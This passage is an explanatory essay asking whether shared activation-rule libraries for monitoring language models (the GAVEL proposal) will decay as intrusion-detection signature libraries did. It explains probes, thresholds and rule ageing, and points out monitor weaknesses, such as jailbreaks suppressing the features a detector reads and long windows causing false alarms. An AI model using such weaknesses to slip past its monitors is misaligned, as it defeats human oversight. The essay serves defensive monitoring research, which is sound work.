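# What the history of signature-based intrusion detection predicts for shared activation rule libraries

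## Signatures, shared rulesets and the proposal to copy them

Signature-based intrusion detection finds attacks on computers by comparing data with patterns from known attacks. Each pattern is called a signature, or detection rule, and data that matches it is marked as malicious. Security teams have shared these rules since the late 1980s, first for viruses and later for network attacks, with mixed results. The rules go out of date, attackers evade them with small changes, they flag harmless data, and they often arrive after the attack. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) proposed the same kind of shared collection for AI safety, with rules that match patterns inside a language model instead of patterns in files or network traffic. Would such a collection decay as the virus and network collections did?

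### A network rule, part by part

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a network or a single computer and raises an alert when it suspects an attack. Suricata is a free system of this type, and its rules are single lines of text. The one below, which Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, print in shortened form, looks for a particular test that the program OpenVAS sends when it scans computers for security holes. (The labels on the right are not part of the rule.)

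```
alert http $EXTERNAL_NET any -> $HOME_NET any (            <- header
  msg:"ET SCAN OpenVASVT RCE Test String in HTTP Request Inbound";  <- message
  flow:established,to_server;                              <- flow
  content:"T3BlblZBU1ZUIFJDRSBUZXN0";                      <- content match
  threshold:type limit, track by_src, count 1, seconds 60;)  <- threshold
```

The first word, `alert`, is the action. Suricata's *Rules Format* lists several others, including `drop`, which blocks the traffic and raises an alert. The header then specifies which traffic the rule applies to, in this case web requests from any outside address to any inside one. `$EXTERNAL_NET` and `$HOME_NET` are placeholders that each organisation fills in with its own addresses in a configuration file, so the same rule works on networks its writer never saw.

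The flow option restricts the rule to data that a client sends to a server over an established connection. The content match does the real work: these 24 characters have to appear in the traffic. They are the phrase "OpenVASVT RCE Test" in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits. Nothing else in the rule identifies the scanner, so if its developers reworded their test, the rule would stay silent. Last comes the threshold, which has no bearing on what matches. It caps the noise. Under the definitions in Suricata's *Thresholding Keywords*, this setting allows one alert per source address per minute, however often the string turns up. (For the detectors further down, "threshold" means something else.)

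What a rule catches depends on which characters its writer picks. An older rule for the same scanner matches the word "OpenVAS" in the field where a program gives its name. That rule catches every OpenVAS scan, including those by testers the organisation has hired, and an analyst who reads the alert can't tell which security hole the scanner was looking for. Teuwen and Zambon recommend the test string because it is more specific, but it covers only one kind of scan. Virus hunters faced the same trade-off. According to an IBM patent, *Automatic immune system for computers and computer networks*, the expert who picks a virus signature wants a string of bytes that always finds the virus and is unlikely to appear in ordinary programs.

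### What happens to the alerts

Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them and tunes the rules, mostly by switching off rules whose detections don't justify their false alarms. Some SOCs also run anomaly detection, which flags departures from a learned model of normal activity, but Teuwen and Zambon report that many still rely heavily on signatures.

Their own data come from a commercial SOC that monitors networks for other organisations. Its ruleset (a maintained collection of detection rules) combined public, commercial and home-made rules, and the team updated it daily. It held about 290,000 rules, counting revisions. Over 390 days at two customers (a large educational institution and an IT company), those rules raised about 30 million alerts and the SOC reported 42 incidents.

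The number of correct alerts among the 30 million could be higher than 42, because one incident can set off many alerts. This SOC also counted an event as an incident only if at least one step of an attack had succeeded, which leaves out accurate alerts about failed attacks. The figures still give a fair idea of the job. Most rules never fire (791 of those meant to prompt an investigation did so in the whole period), a few fire constantly, and people have to find the handful of alerts that matter.

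### How sharing took hold

Early virus signatures circulated on paper. In February 1990 the English newsletter Virus Bulletin (1990) printed a page of 58 hexadecimal patterns for viruses on IBM personal computers. Subscribers could type them into the search routine of an ordinary disk utility. The entry for the Brain virus gives sixteen bytes and notes where in the virus they occur. The Cascade virus already needed four entries, because it existed in several versions and no single string matched them all. Eleven months later, the list in Virus Bulletin (1991) filled many pages.

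Some antivirus vendors didn't want to share their signatures, so they planted signatures for nonexistent viruses to expose rivals who copied them. In CRN's *Early Days On The Antivirus Front*, a former antivirus developer admits to inventing one for a "Capon" virus. Other small companies depended on search strings from IBM's scanner, according to Bitdefender's *the nineties malware creators start building communities*. Publishing a pattern didn't guarantee that anyone would use it. In October 1990, Virus Bulletin complained that the Norton Anti-Virus had passed a batch of infected files as clean, although the newsletter had been printing the patterns for those viruses for months.

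Open sharing of network rules began in earnest with Snort, which the engineer Martin Roesch wrote in 1998. His paper *Snort* (Roesch, 1999) gives money and speed as the reasons. Snort was free, while commercial intrusion detection cost at least thousands of dollars and sometimes hundreds of thousands. Vendors could also be slow to issue a signature for a new attack, but Snort users could write their own by running the attack on a test network, recording the traffic, finding some bytes peculiar to it and putting those bytes in a rule. Once they knew the bytes, writing the rule took minutes. When the hacker group L0pht announced a new denial-of-service attack in August 1999, users released Snort rules for it the same day. Roesch thanked them for contributing rules to what he called a "slowly growing library".

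The library format spread to other tools. Suricata, whose first standard release came in 2010, has a rule language similar to Snort's. YARA (2008) applies the idea to files, with rules that describe the text and bytes typical of a piece of malware, and Sigma applies it to logs of computer activity. Most people now use existing rulesets instead of writing their own, according to Suricata's manual, which points beginners to a free ruleset called Emerging Threats Open.

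Roesch's two reasons don't fully explain why people shared rules, since free software and quick rule-writing would also suit people who kept their rules to themselves. Shared rules are useful because attackers reuse their tools. The bytes sent to one network will later be sent to others, and a line of text that describes them is easy to copy and needs only local addresses to run. Sharing activation rules likewise depends on the same misuse occurring in many places and on a description written in one place working in others.

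### Reading a model instead of a packet

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, one layer of the network after another. Rozenfeld and colleagues put the length of one list at roughly 3,000 to 8,000 numbers in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Researchers can't read these numbers directly, so they use probes to partly interpret them. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a score for some property, such as whether the model is making a threat. To train one, researchers typically run texts with and without the property through the model, record the activations, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart.

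Someone can rephrase or disguise a harmful request to get past a text filter, but the model still has to represent the request's meaning to answer it. Probes are attractive because they might detect that meaning regardless of the exact wording.

A network rule either matches or doesn't, but a probe gives a score, say between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it has to choose a threshold above which a case is flagged. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones, and at a threshold of 0.5 the probe flags 95 of the harmful and 10 of the harmless. Its true-positive rate, the share of harmful cases it flags, is 95%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 2%. Together the two rates make up its operating point. Raising the threshold to 0.8 might lower them to 80% and 0.4%, so the probe would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful conversations.

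Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 95 out of 105, or about 90%. It is that high mostly because a sixth of the test set was harmful. In ordinary use, the share of all cases that are harmful, called the base rate, may be tiny. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the same probe will flag 95 harmful conversations and 1,998 harmless ones out of 100,000, and its precision will drop below 5%.

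Researchers often report AUROC (AUC in many papers), a single figure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

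A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable detector. For comparison, Rozenfeld and colleagues tested existing methods, including CAST, which also reads activations. On scams by fake customer-service agents, CAST reached an AUROC of 0.94 but flagged 96% of the harmless conversations at the threshold in use. It ranked the cases well, but its threshold was badly set. Anyone who shares detectors, or recipes for them, therefore has to ask whether thresholds transfer as well as rankings do.

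### The proposal, and how to test the analogy

*GAVEL*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, divides the work of detection between a community and whoever runs a model. The community shares three kinds of text: a vocabulary of cognitive elements (named, detectable units of model behaviour, such as making a threat), short example texts that evoke each element, and activation rules that combine the elements. The rule for tax-authority scams, for instance, fires when a model both makes threats and deals with taxation. Whoever runs a model then feeds the example texts through it and trains a detector on the resulting activations. The shared text is therefore not specific to any model, and, as with Suricata's rules, each operator has to supply a local part. That part is much larger than in Suricata, because the operator must train a classifier, which may turn out well or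 badly, rather than fill in a list of addresses.

Rozenfeld and colleagues base their case for sharing on computer security, where, they write, rule sharing has "proven effective at scaling security across organizations". They credit it with precision, flexibility and rules that people can interpret. They cite Snort, YARA and OSSEC (a tool that monitors individual computers), which shows that people built and adopted such systems, but they cite no measurements of how shared rules performed in use. Such measurements exist, and the SOC with 30 million alerts and 42 incidents suggests that calling rule sharing "effective" leaves out a lot of work by analysts.

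However, a bad record in one field proves nothing about another unless the same causes are at work. For each known failure of signature libraries, we therefore need to find out what caused it in security and whether that cause is also present when rules are applied to activations. Four of these failures matter most.

Rule rot is a rule's loss of usefulness over time as attacks, environments or the monitored system change. A signature describes something the attacker sends, so new attack tools can leave it with nothing to match. A probe has that problem too, and perhaps a second one. It reads numbers that the defender's own model computes, and these can shift when the developer updates the model, even if attackers change nothing.

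Variants could evade virus signatures because an attacker could change a program's bytes without changing what it did. The Spanish Telecom virus of 1990 carried randomised instructions and two alternative opening sections, and Virus Bulletin had to print a separate search string for each. Rozenfeld and colleagues think it is harder to change a model's activations and still get the harmful output, since a scam that depends on threats is hard to run without the model representing a threat, but they leave attacks of this kind to future work. If they are right, the main reason variants evaded virus signatures applies much less to activation rules.

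False alarms occur because some harmless data matches the pattern, and harmless data is far more common than attacks. Neither fact is specific to networks, so here the burden of proof is on anyone who expects activation rules to avoid false alarms.

Finally, late updates combine two delays. Someone has to notice a new attack and write the rule, and then the rule has to reach everyone else. *Method and apparatus for detecting a presence of a computer virus*, a patent from the early years of antivirus software, says it took several months for a substantial fraction of customers to get a new signature. The internet has largely removed that delivery delay, for activation rules as much as for any other text, but someone still has to notice the attack. Activation rules may also add a step, because a rule that recombines existing cognitive elements can be used immediately, but one that needs a new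 element has to wait until each model's owner has trained a detector for it.

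## How an activation rule is written and run

GAVEL's rule against phishing, in which a message tricks people into clicking a link or giving away their details, is a few words long. Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote it in a syntax similar to Snort's and Suricata's (labels added):

```
refuse if task:creating_content          <- action, then first condition
  AND (directive:click                   <- plus at least one of these
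       OR directive:grant
       OR directive:personal_information)
```

An activation rule starts with the action, as a Suricata rule does. The Suricata rule for the OpenVAS scanner contained the 24 characters to look for, so any copy of Suricata could run it. But the condition `task:creating_content` only names a cognitive element, so the activation rule can't run until the model's owner has trained a detector for that element.

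### From example sentences to a detector

GAVEL's vocabulary has 23 elements. Seven are directives the model gives a person, such as to click a link or send money. Three are tasks: creating content, building trust and writing database queries. Six are behaviors, such as threatening someone or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation or personal information.

Choosing elements takes judgement. Very narrow elements mean that a rule against hate speech has to list every variety of it, while very broad ones bring back the false alarms. Rozenfeld and colleagues advise starting from one concrete misuse (such as a financial scam over the phone, rather than "all phone scams"), naming the few elements it involves, and then writing the rule.

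Each element needs an excitation dataset, which is a few hundred short texts that express it. One example for threats is "You will regret this unless you pay me." People can write these texts, but GPT-4.1 wrote all of them for the experiments.

Rozenfeld and colleagues first fed the sentences to the model and recorded its activations, but these were only weakly related to the element. So they put each sentence inside an instruction, "Think about ⟨element⟩ while revising the following", and recorded the activations while the model wrote its revision. Detectors trained this way classified the elements more accurately than detectors trained on plain reading, or on revising without any mention of the element. However, the training data come from a model instructed to think about threats, while in real use the detector has to recognise a threat without that instruction.

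GAVEL reads the output of the attention step, the first of two main steps in each layer of a language model. This step brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second step, called the MLP, then processes each token separately. In a comparison on Mistral-7B, a small open model, detectors that read attention outputs caught 95.5% of harmful dialogues on average, compared with 82.3% for those that read the MLP. Much of that gap comes from one category, racist content, where the rates were 100% and 31%. Over the other eight categories, they were 95% and 89%.

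Of the four layer ranges tested on Mistral-7B, GAVEL worked best with layers 13 to 26 (of 32). It joins the attention outputs of those layers end to end, which gives one very long list of numbers per token. A model with a different number of layers would need a different range, so its owner has to repeat the search or guess.

The detector is a small recurrent network, a type of neural network that reads a sequence in order and keeps a running memory of it. It takes in five tokens at a time and outputs 23 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each element. These numbers don't have to add up to 1, because a model can make a threat and discuss taxes at the same time. The network learned from 300 samples per element, a fifth of them set aside for checking, and each sample was labelled with exactly one element. Real conversations mix elements, and the detector learned to recognise combinations even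 though its training data contained none. In 54% of the harmful dialogues that GAVEL caught, it found several elements on a single token.

The detector's 23 elements share one network, so adding a 24th means retraining it, which can shift the scores of the other 23. By contrast, adding a signature to Suricata doesn't change what the existing signatures match. The detector also needs a threshold for each element, which Rozenfeld and colleagues set using 50 harmful conversations from each misuse category and 20 checked dialogues for each element. If a shared library held only rules and excitation texts, every owner would have to find such conversations themselves.

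### The phishing rule, token by token

Once the detector is trained, running a rule is simple logic. At each token, GAVEL compares the 23 scores with their thresholds and updates a presence vector, a list with a 1 for each element that has appeared recently and a 0 for each that hasn't. "Recently" means within a window of the last N tokens. The rule is then a formula over the presence vector. For phishing it is

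`c8 AND (c2 OR c6 OR c20)`

where c8 is creating content, c2 is telling someone to click, c6 is telling someone to provide something, and c20 is the topic of personal information.

The formula and the readable rule differ slightly. The readable rule has "grant" where the formula has c6, but in the vocabulary c6 is "Provide/Give" and "Grant/Approve" is c5. The readable rule also presents personal information as a directive, although c20 is a topic. This is presumably a slip, but it matters because a topic is much easier to trigger than a directive. Read literally, the formula covers any content that contains sensitive personal data, so a model helping someone write a CV could trigger it.

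Suppose a user asks a model for a text message that looks like it came from a bank, and the model begins: "Your account is locked. Click here to confirm your password." The scores below are invented. For simplicity, the example treats each word as one token, omits punctuation, and gives every element a threshold of 0.5.

| Token | c8 create content | c2 click | c6 provide | c20 personal information | Elements present so far | Does the rule hold? | Confidence |
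|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | c8 | no | 0.27 |
| account | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 | c8 | no | 0.41 |
| is | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.12 | c8 | no | 0.42 |
| locked | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 | c8 | no | 0.42 |
| Click | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.13 | c8, c2 | yes | 0.91 |
| here | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.12 | c8, c2 | yes | 0.91 |
| to | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.18 | c8, c2 | yes | 0.91 |
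| confirm | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.42 | c8, c2, c6 | yes | 0.91 |
| your | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.44 | c8, c2, c6 | yes | 0.91 |
| password | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 | c8, c2, c6, c20 | yes | 0.92 |

The rule fires at "Click", the first token at which c8 and one of the other three have both appeared. If the action is to stop the model, the user gets four words and no link. If the action is only to raise an alert, the message continues to the end, and whoever reads the alert can see which elements were present and which words triggered them. GAVEL can also replace the output with a prepared reply, or steer the model by changing its activations. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only whether rules fire when they should, not these responses.

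An element stays in the presence vector until the window moves past it, and in the experiments the window usually covered the whole conversation. Unrelated requests can therefore trigger a rule together. Suppose someone asks how to restart a router and the model tells them to click "Settings", which switches on c2. Half an hour later the same person asks for a birthday invitation, which switches on c8. Both conditions now hold, so the phishing rule fires, although neither request involved phishing. A shorter window would prevent this false alarm but make it easier to miss a romance scam, where the flattery may come long before the request for money.

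### The confidence score

The last column of the table is a score that lets an operator make a rule more or less sensitive. For a rule that requires k elements, Rozenfeld and colleagues multiply the elements' probabilities and take the k-th root, which is the geometric mean:

`score = (p1 × p2 × ... × pk)^(1/k)`

They define it for rules that contain only ANDs. The phishing rule also contains ORs, so it is split into three pairs: c8 with c2, c8 with c6, and c8 with c20. The table shows the value for the best pair, calculated from each element's highest probability so far. At "locked", the best pair is c8 with c20, which gives √(0.90 × 0.20) = 0.42. At "Click", it is c8 with c2, which gives √(0.90 × 0.93) = 0.91.

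A missing element lowers the geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. If a rule's three required elements score 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, their ordinary average is 0.65, which looks like a fairly confident match, but their geometric mean is 0.36. This effect shrinks as the number of required elements grows. With four elements at 0.95 and a fifth at 0.05, the geometric mean is 0.53, so at a threshold of 0.5 the rule would fire with one of its conditions essentially absent. None of the nine published rules requires more than three elements at once. Longer rules would work better with the plain yes-or-no version or a higher threshold.

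### How well the nine rules worked

Rozenfeld and colleagues wrote rules for nine kinds of misuse. For each, they had 150 harmful dialogues (50 of which went into setting the thresholds) and 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. For racism, the harmless dialogues included questions about the culture and history of particular ethnic groups. Each dialogue had between 7 and 18 exchanges. These are the rates from the main comparison, which used Mistral-7B:

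| Misuse | The rule fires if the model... | Harmful dialogues caught | Similar harmless dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | creates content, and either tells someone to click or provide something or touches on personal information | 95% | 0% |
| SQL injection (code that tricks a database) | writes a database query with incorrect syntax | 89% | 0% |
| Delusion | is conspiratorial, and also sycophantic, emotionally engaging or posing as a human | 90% | 0% |
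| Anti-LGBTQ content | creates content on LGBTQ topics with threats or hate speech | 100% | 0% |
| Elections | creates content on electoral politics | 99% | 2% |
| Racism | creates content on ethnic or racial identity with threats or hate speech | 99% | 0% |
| Tax-authority scam | threatens someone and deals with taxation | 86% | 2% |
| Romance scam | engages emotionally, builds trust or poses as a human, and gives a directive or mentions payment tools | 100% | 0% |
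| E-commerce scam | deals with personal information and payment tools, and gives a directive | 90% | 0% |

The activation rules had an average AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.97 for a simpler detector that also reads activations but learns each misuse category as a whole, without elements or rules. The difference comes almost entirely from phishing (0.99 against 0.89) and elections (0.99 against 0.90). In the other seven categories, the two detectors were within 0.02 of each other, and the simpler one was slightly ahead in three.

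GAVEL looks better at the thresholds in use than it does by AUROC. The simpler detector flagged 7% of the similar harmless dialogues on average, and 35% of those about phishing, while GAVEL flagged less than 0.5%. GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B took for each token, an increase of under 1%, and used about 150 MB of graphics memory.

The false-positive rates deserve some caution, because they differ from one part of the paper to another. For racism, the main comparison has 0%, a comparison with GPT-4 has 2%, and the comparison of attention outputs with the MLP has 9%. For e-commerce scams the three figures are 0%, 4% and 14%. Separate training runs could explain this. If they do, the same texts and rules can produce a detector with almost no false alarms on one occasion and a rather noisy one on another. (The total number of conversations is off as well. The paper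 has 14,950, but nine categories of 650 make 5,850. It takes 23 sets of 650, one for each element, to reach the larger number.)

### Ordinary conversations

Most of what a deployed model processes is nothing like misuse, so Rozenfeld and colleagues ran GAVEL on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections, as well as on the harder dialogues that closely resemble misuse. UltraChat contains exchanges with an AI assistant, many of them requests to explain or write something, and DialogSum contains everyday conversations between people. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the UltraChat conversations and 0.8% of those from DialogSum.

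The full table of results has the same two figures, but another version of it has 6% and 0%. The comparison of attention outputs with the MLP gives only one figure for harmless data, 1%. The 8.8% is the best figure for planning because it appears in both the text and the full table, and because UltraChat is closer to how people use a chatbot.

The simpler detector did better on these conversations, flagging 3% of UltraChat and none of DialogSum. So breaking misuse into elements reduced false alarms on harmless conversations about sensitive subjects but apparently increased them on everyday requests. One likely reason is that four of the nine rules include creating content as a condition, and people ask chatbots to create content all the time. Those rules then need only one or two more elements to appear somewhere in the conversation. This weakens a central claim for GAVEL, that rules over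 elements are more precise than detectors for whole categories, because whether it holds depends on which harmless conversations one counts.

### A language model as the judge

GAVEL was also compared with GPT-4, which read the dialogues as plain text. Without GAVEL's rules in its prompt, GPT-4 caught 92% of the harmful dialogues, averaged over the nine categories, and flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones. GAVEL averaged 94% and 1%. Activation rules therefore had no clear advantage in accuracy over a large model reading the conversation when the misuse was undisguised, but they cost less to run and did better on disguised conversations.

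GPT-4's false-positive rate on elections rose from 0% to 30% when the researchers gave it the definitions behind GAVEL's rules. The elections rule covers any content about electoral politics, so a judge who takes it literally will flag a neutral article about a campaign. GAVEL's own detector flagged only 1% of the same dialogues. It had apparently learned something narrower than the rule's wording, which can only have come from the example texts. Anyone who audits a shared library by reading the rules alone could therefore misjudge what the rules catch.

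### Machine-written test data

GPT-4.1 wrote both the excitation texts and the test dialogues, and GPT-5 checked the dialogues. The detector can't have succeeded just by recognising GPT-4.1's style, since GPT-4.1 wrote both the harmful and harmless dialogues. But the threats in both the training and test sets are the kind GPT-4.1 writes, and real scammers may write differently. On an outside collection of phishing requests, rules from GAVEL's automatic rule writer caught 76%, compared with 95% for the handwritten rule on GPT-4.1's dialogues.

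GPT-4.1 also wrote the assistant's side of each dialogue, so Mistral-7B was processing another model's harmful text, not composing its own. GAVEL is meant to detect harmful behavior while a model is engaging in it, which these tests did not directly measure.

### What a library could hold

In their conference slides, Rozenfeld and colleagues envision public and private rule collections existing side by side. A model's owner would copy rules from a public collection, edit them, and contribute new ones. Some rules come in numbered versions, such as a "Gov. Standard v1.0". The code and a first ruleset are on GitHub. According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, GAVEL was still a research project when its developers were due to present it at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2026. Its rules have no history of use to compare with Snort's, so any forecast of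 how they will age has to start from what people would share, and there are at least three possibilities.

GAVEL (Rozenfeld and colleagues) shares texts and rules. Each model's owner builds a detector from the shared texts, much as a programmer compiles source code for a particular machine. GAVEL tested this on four models with between four and eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The same texts and rules worked on all four, although the smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations. A company that keeps its model secret can also use such a library, because it never has to share the model's activations.

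**Trained probe weights.** The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. If someone publishes the weights, other people can run the probe without training it themselves. But the weights refer to positions in one model's list of activations, and another model may store the same information elsewhere.

A toy example with two activations shows why a probe built for one model can fail on another. In model A, a threat gives the activations (1, 0) and talk of taxes gives (0, 1). A new message that is mostly a threat but also mentions taxes gives (0.8, 0.6). A probe for threats only has to read the first number, 0.8. Model B represents the same things equally well, but its activations are rotated by 90 degrees, so threats give (0, 1), taxes give (−1, 0), and the new message gives (−0.6, 0.8). The probe from model A still reads the first number,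 which is now −0.6, and misses the threat.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids this problem by describing each text by its angles to a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. In the toy example, the cosine of the angle between the new message and the threat is 0.8 in both models, and the cosine for taxes is 0.6, so a probe that reads these cosines gives the same answer in A and B. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so transferred probes perform somewhat worse in practice. On average, they kept at least 85% of the AUROC above chance that a probe trained on the same model had. If the original probe scored 0.95, which is 0.45 above chance, the transferred probe would score about 0.88. The method needs no labelled examples from the new model, but the new model still has to process the anchors,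 so here too the library would have to contain texts as well as weights.

Another approach is to compute how one model's activations map onto another's and convert the probe accordingly. An earlier paper, *Plato's Key*, did this for factual knowledge by finding the rotation that best aligned two models' activations. However, *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which studied six models from four families, found that probes don't necessarily transfer better between models whose activations match more closely.

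**Feature identifiers.** A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks a model's activations down into a dictionary of directions, called features, of which only a few are active at any time. As *Mood Matters* (2026) explains, the dictionary has many more entries than the model has activations, so it can separate concepts that individual activations mix together. Only some features have a clear meaning, such as a topic or a tone. Each feature has a number, so a rule could be as short as "alert if feature 12,345 exceeds 4".

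*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) already lists 25 features of Llama-3.1-8B that are useful against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), with short descriptions and links to their pages on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. Its method ignores the descriptions when selecting features because automatic descriptions are still unreliable. Many of the selected features weaken during a jailbreak, so a rule that fires when they are strong would miss the attack. Rozenfeld and colleagues preferred excitation texts to sparse autoencoders, arguing that autoencoders are expensive to train and may never produce a feature for the concept a rule needs.

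### Which of these is most like a signature?

Feature identifiers are the most similar to Snort signatures. Like the OpenVAS string, an identifier is short and exact, and it runs without any training if the user has the right model and dictionary. Probe weights come second because they are also ready to run, but people can't read them. GAVEL's texts are the least similar, even though only GAVEL's rules look like Snort's. The texts are closer to Sigma rules, which each organisation converts into the query language of its own log system, but training a detector on GAVEL's texts is less predictable than converting a Sigma rule.

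Resembling a signature does not help an activation rule age better. The OpenVAS string stays the same when an organisation replaces its servers, but feature 12,345 exists only in one dictionary for one layer of one model, and a probe's weights are also tied to one model. A single model update could therefore make all of that model's feature identifiers and probe weights unreliable at once. Rules that use them would still produce scores, so people might not notice the problem.

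A library of texts holds up better when the model is updated. A sentence such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" is still a threat after the update. The detector trained on the old version may become unreliable, but its owner can run the 6,900 samples (300 for each of 23 elements) through the new version and train another. The texts go out of date only when people start misusing models in ways the texts don't cover, a problem network signatures also have.

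The drawback is that nobody can test an activation rule once for everyone. Every organisation that installs the OpenVAS rule looks for the same string, but if 500 model owners compile GAVEL's phishing rule, they get 500 different detectors, each with its own error rates, and the person who wrote the rule has seen only one of them.

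## How security rules age

The text of a security rule stays the same until someone edits it. An old rule stops being useful because the attack, the harmless activity around it, or the data the rule reads has changed.

### Three causes of rule rot

Attackers often use programs that are already common on Windows computers, such as the command-line tool PowerShell, and they sometimes rename the file to make it less conspicuous. Many Windows programs also carry their original name inside the file. One Sigma rule fires when this inner name is on a list of sensitive programs but the file has a different name. An early version of the list included "powershell.exe" but not "pwsh.dll", the inner name of Microsoft's newer edition of PowerShell. Until the maintainers added it, an attacker could rename the newer edition and get past the rule. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*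 (Long and Evans, 2026) traces how the maintainers later added several more programs. The old rule still worked on the programs it listed, but attackers could rename others without triggering it.

Harmless software changes too. Another Sigma rule fires when someone deletes or disables an important scheduled task in Windows, such as one used by Defender, the built-in antivirus program. An attacker might do this to weaken the computer's defences. But Defender removes and re-adds its own tasks when it upgrades, so each upgrade raised an alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reports that in December 2022 a maintainer added an exception for actions by the computer's own account rather than a person's. The fix was reasonable, but it also exempts an attacker who has gained enough control of the computer to act through that account.

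The remaining cause is a change in the logs. Long and Evans follow a Sigma rule that fires when someone tells Defender not to scan a particular file or folder. In every version below, the rule looks for the same text, the location where Windows stores these exclusions, but it looks in different places:

| Version of the rule | Log event it reads | Field it searches |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a change to Windows settings, recorded by the monitoring tool Sysmon | `TargetObject` |
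| 4 | a change to Defender's settings, recorded by Defender | `New Value` |
| 5 | same as version 4 | `New_Value` |
| 10 | same as version 4 | `NewValue` |

If a log field is named `NewValue` but the rule searches `New_Value`, the search runs normally and finds nothing. Neither an attacker nor a harmless program caused the failure. Among the ways security rules fail, this is the closest to the problem of a model update, where the defender's own system changes the numbers that a probe reads.

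These causes also differ in how easily people notice them. When harmless activity starts to match a rule, analysts get many false alerts and complain. When the attack or the field name changes, the rule stops producing alerts, but analysts would also see no alerts if nobody were attacking. Records of edits therefore probably include most of the problems caused by harmless activity and a much smaller share of the others.

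### Nine years of edits

Long and Evans compiled the fullest record of edits to rules for computer logs. It covers 6,859 rules, 4,204 from Sigma and 2,655 from the public collection of Splunk, a company that makes software for searching logs. The Sigma histories begin in December 2016 and the Splunk histories in December 2018, and both run to April 2026. Long and Evans kept track of each rule when it was renamed or moved.

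Most edits to a rule's file have nothing to do with what it detects. They fix a description, say, or change how the results look. To set these aside, Long and Evans translated the Sigma rules into Splunk's query language and turned each version of a rule into a tree. Take this simplified rule:

`(parent = mmc OR parent = services) AND process = powershell`

The three comparisons are the leaves of the tree, which branches at each AND or OR. Long and Evans put the branches in a standard order, so swapping "mmc" and "services" gives the same tree. A program then matched the parts of each version with those of the next, and whatever it couldn't match counted as an addition or a removal. Long and Evans also scored each edit by size. Changing the value in a comparison scores 0.8 points, adding or removing a comparison scores 1, and adding or removing an AND or OR scores 3. The median edit scored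 2 in both collections.

Only 12,902 of 146,566 revisions (9%) changed the tree, and detection changed even less often. Two versions with the same tree always match the same events, but versions with different trees may do so too. If a maintainer rewrites "A or B or C" as "any of A, B, C", the score counts several deletions even though the rule matches the same events as before. Most of the largest edits were of this kind.

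| | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Rules whose detection logic changed at least once | 56.0% | 56.2% |
| Median time to the first change, for rules that had one | 60 days | 148 days |
| Changed rules with both additions and removals | 56.6% | 55.9% |
| Rules changed more than two years after their creation* | 30.1% | 32.1% |
| Rules never changed* | 32.8% | 37.7% |

*Only rules with at least three years of history.

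The early changes are weak evidence of ageing. A rule that needs fixing after 60 days was probably wrong from the start, and someone noticed only after two months of use. Changes made after more than two years are stronger evidence, and about three in ten of the older rules had at least one such change.

Some late edits have nothing to do with ageing. Sigma's rule for Mimikatz, a popular tool for stealing passwords, dates from December 2016 and was a short list of keywords for years. In December 2021 the maintainers added about 180 conditions, mostly names of Mimikatz commands. Two weeks later they removed about 150 because searching for so many keywords slowed everything down. The maintainers of a Splunk rule for new administrator accounts went from a broad version, which could fire on a single suspicious event, to a narrow one, which required two, and back again in three consecutive revisions.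 They tried a mixture 13 months later. They seem to have been undecided about the design, which would explain the edits without any change in attacks or networks.

More than half of the changed rules had both additions and removals, but most of these rules were not changed back and forth. In about two thirds of them, the additions and removals came only in the same revision, as when someone replaces one condition with another. To better understand what maintainers were trying to do, Long and Evans had GPT-5 label the purpose of each change and checked its labels against the trees. By this measure, 30% of the changed Sigma rules and 26% of the Splunk rules alternated between catching more attacks and raising fewer false alarms.

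The labels also fit the idea that people notice false alarms sooner than missed attacks. The median gap between two successive changes to a Sigma rule was 32 days when both aimed to reduce false alarms and 125 days when both aimed to catch more.

In Sigma, new rules and changes to detection logic increased together from 2019 to 2022. Changes then fell sharply, although the collection still had 3,921 active rules in April 2026. Splunk's collection had no comparable fall, and its changes surged around 2025. Sigma's contributors may have stopped maintaining their old rules, but a drop in new rules could also reduce the total, because many changes come in a rule's first months. Since August 2024, Sigma has also let people keep exceptions in separate files, which may not appear in the histories of individual rules. That can't explain a fall that began around 2022, but it may have exaggerated the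 later part.

### A rule that nobody touched for ten quarters

One of the Splunk rules is meant to detect lateral movement, in which an attacker who has broken into one computer uses it to reach others on the same network. Windows runs many remote commands through a few background programs. If one of those programs starts PowerShell, someone may be controlling the computer from elsewhere. The table shows the rule's original and latest logic.

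| | Late 2021 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
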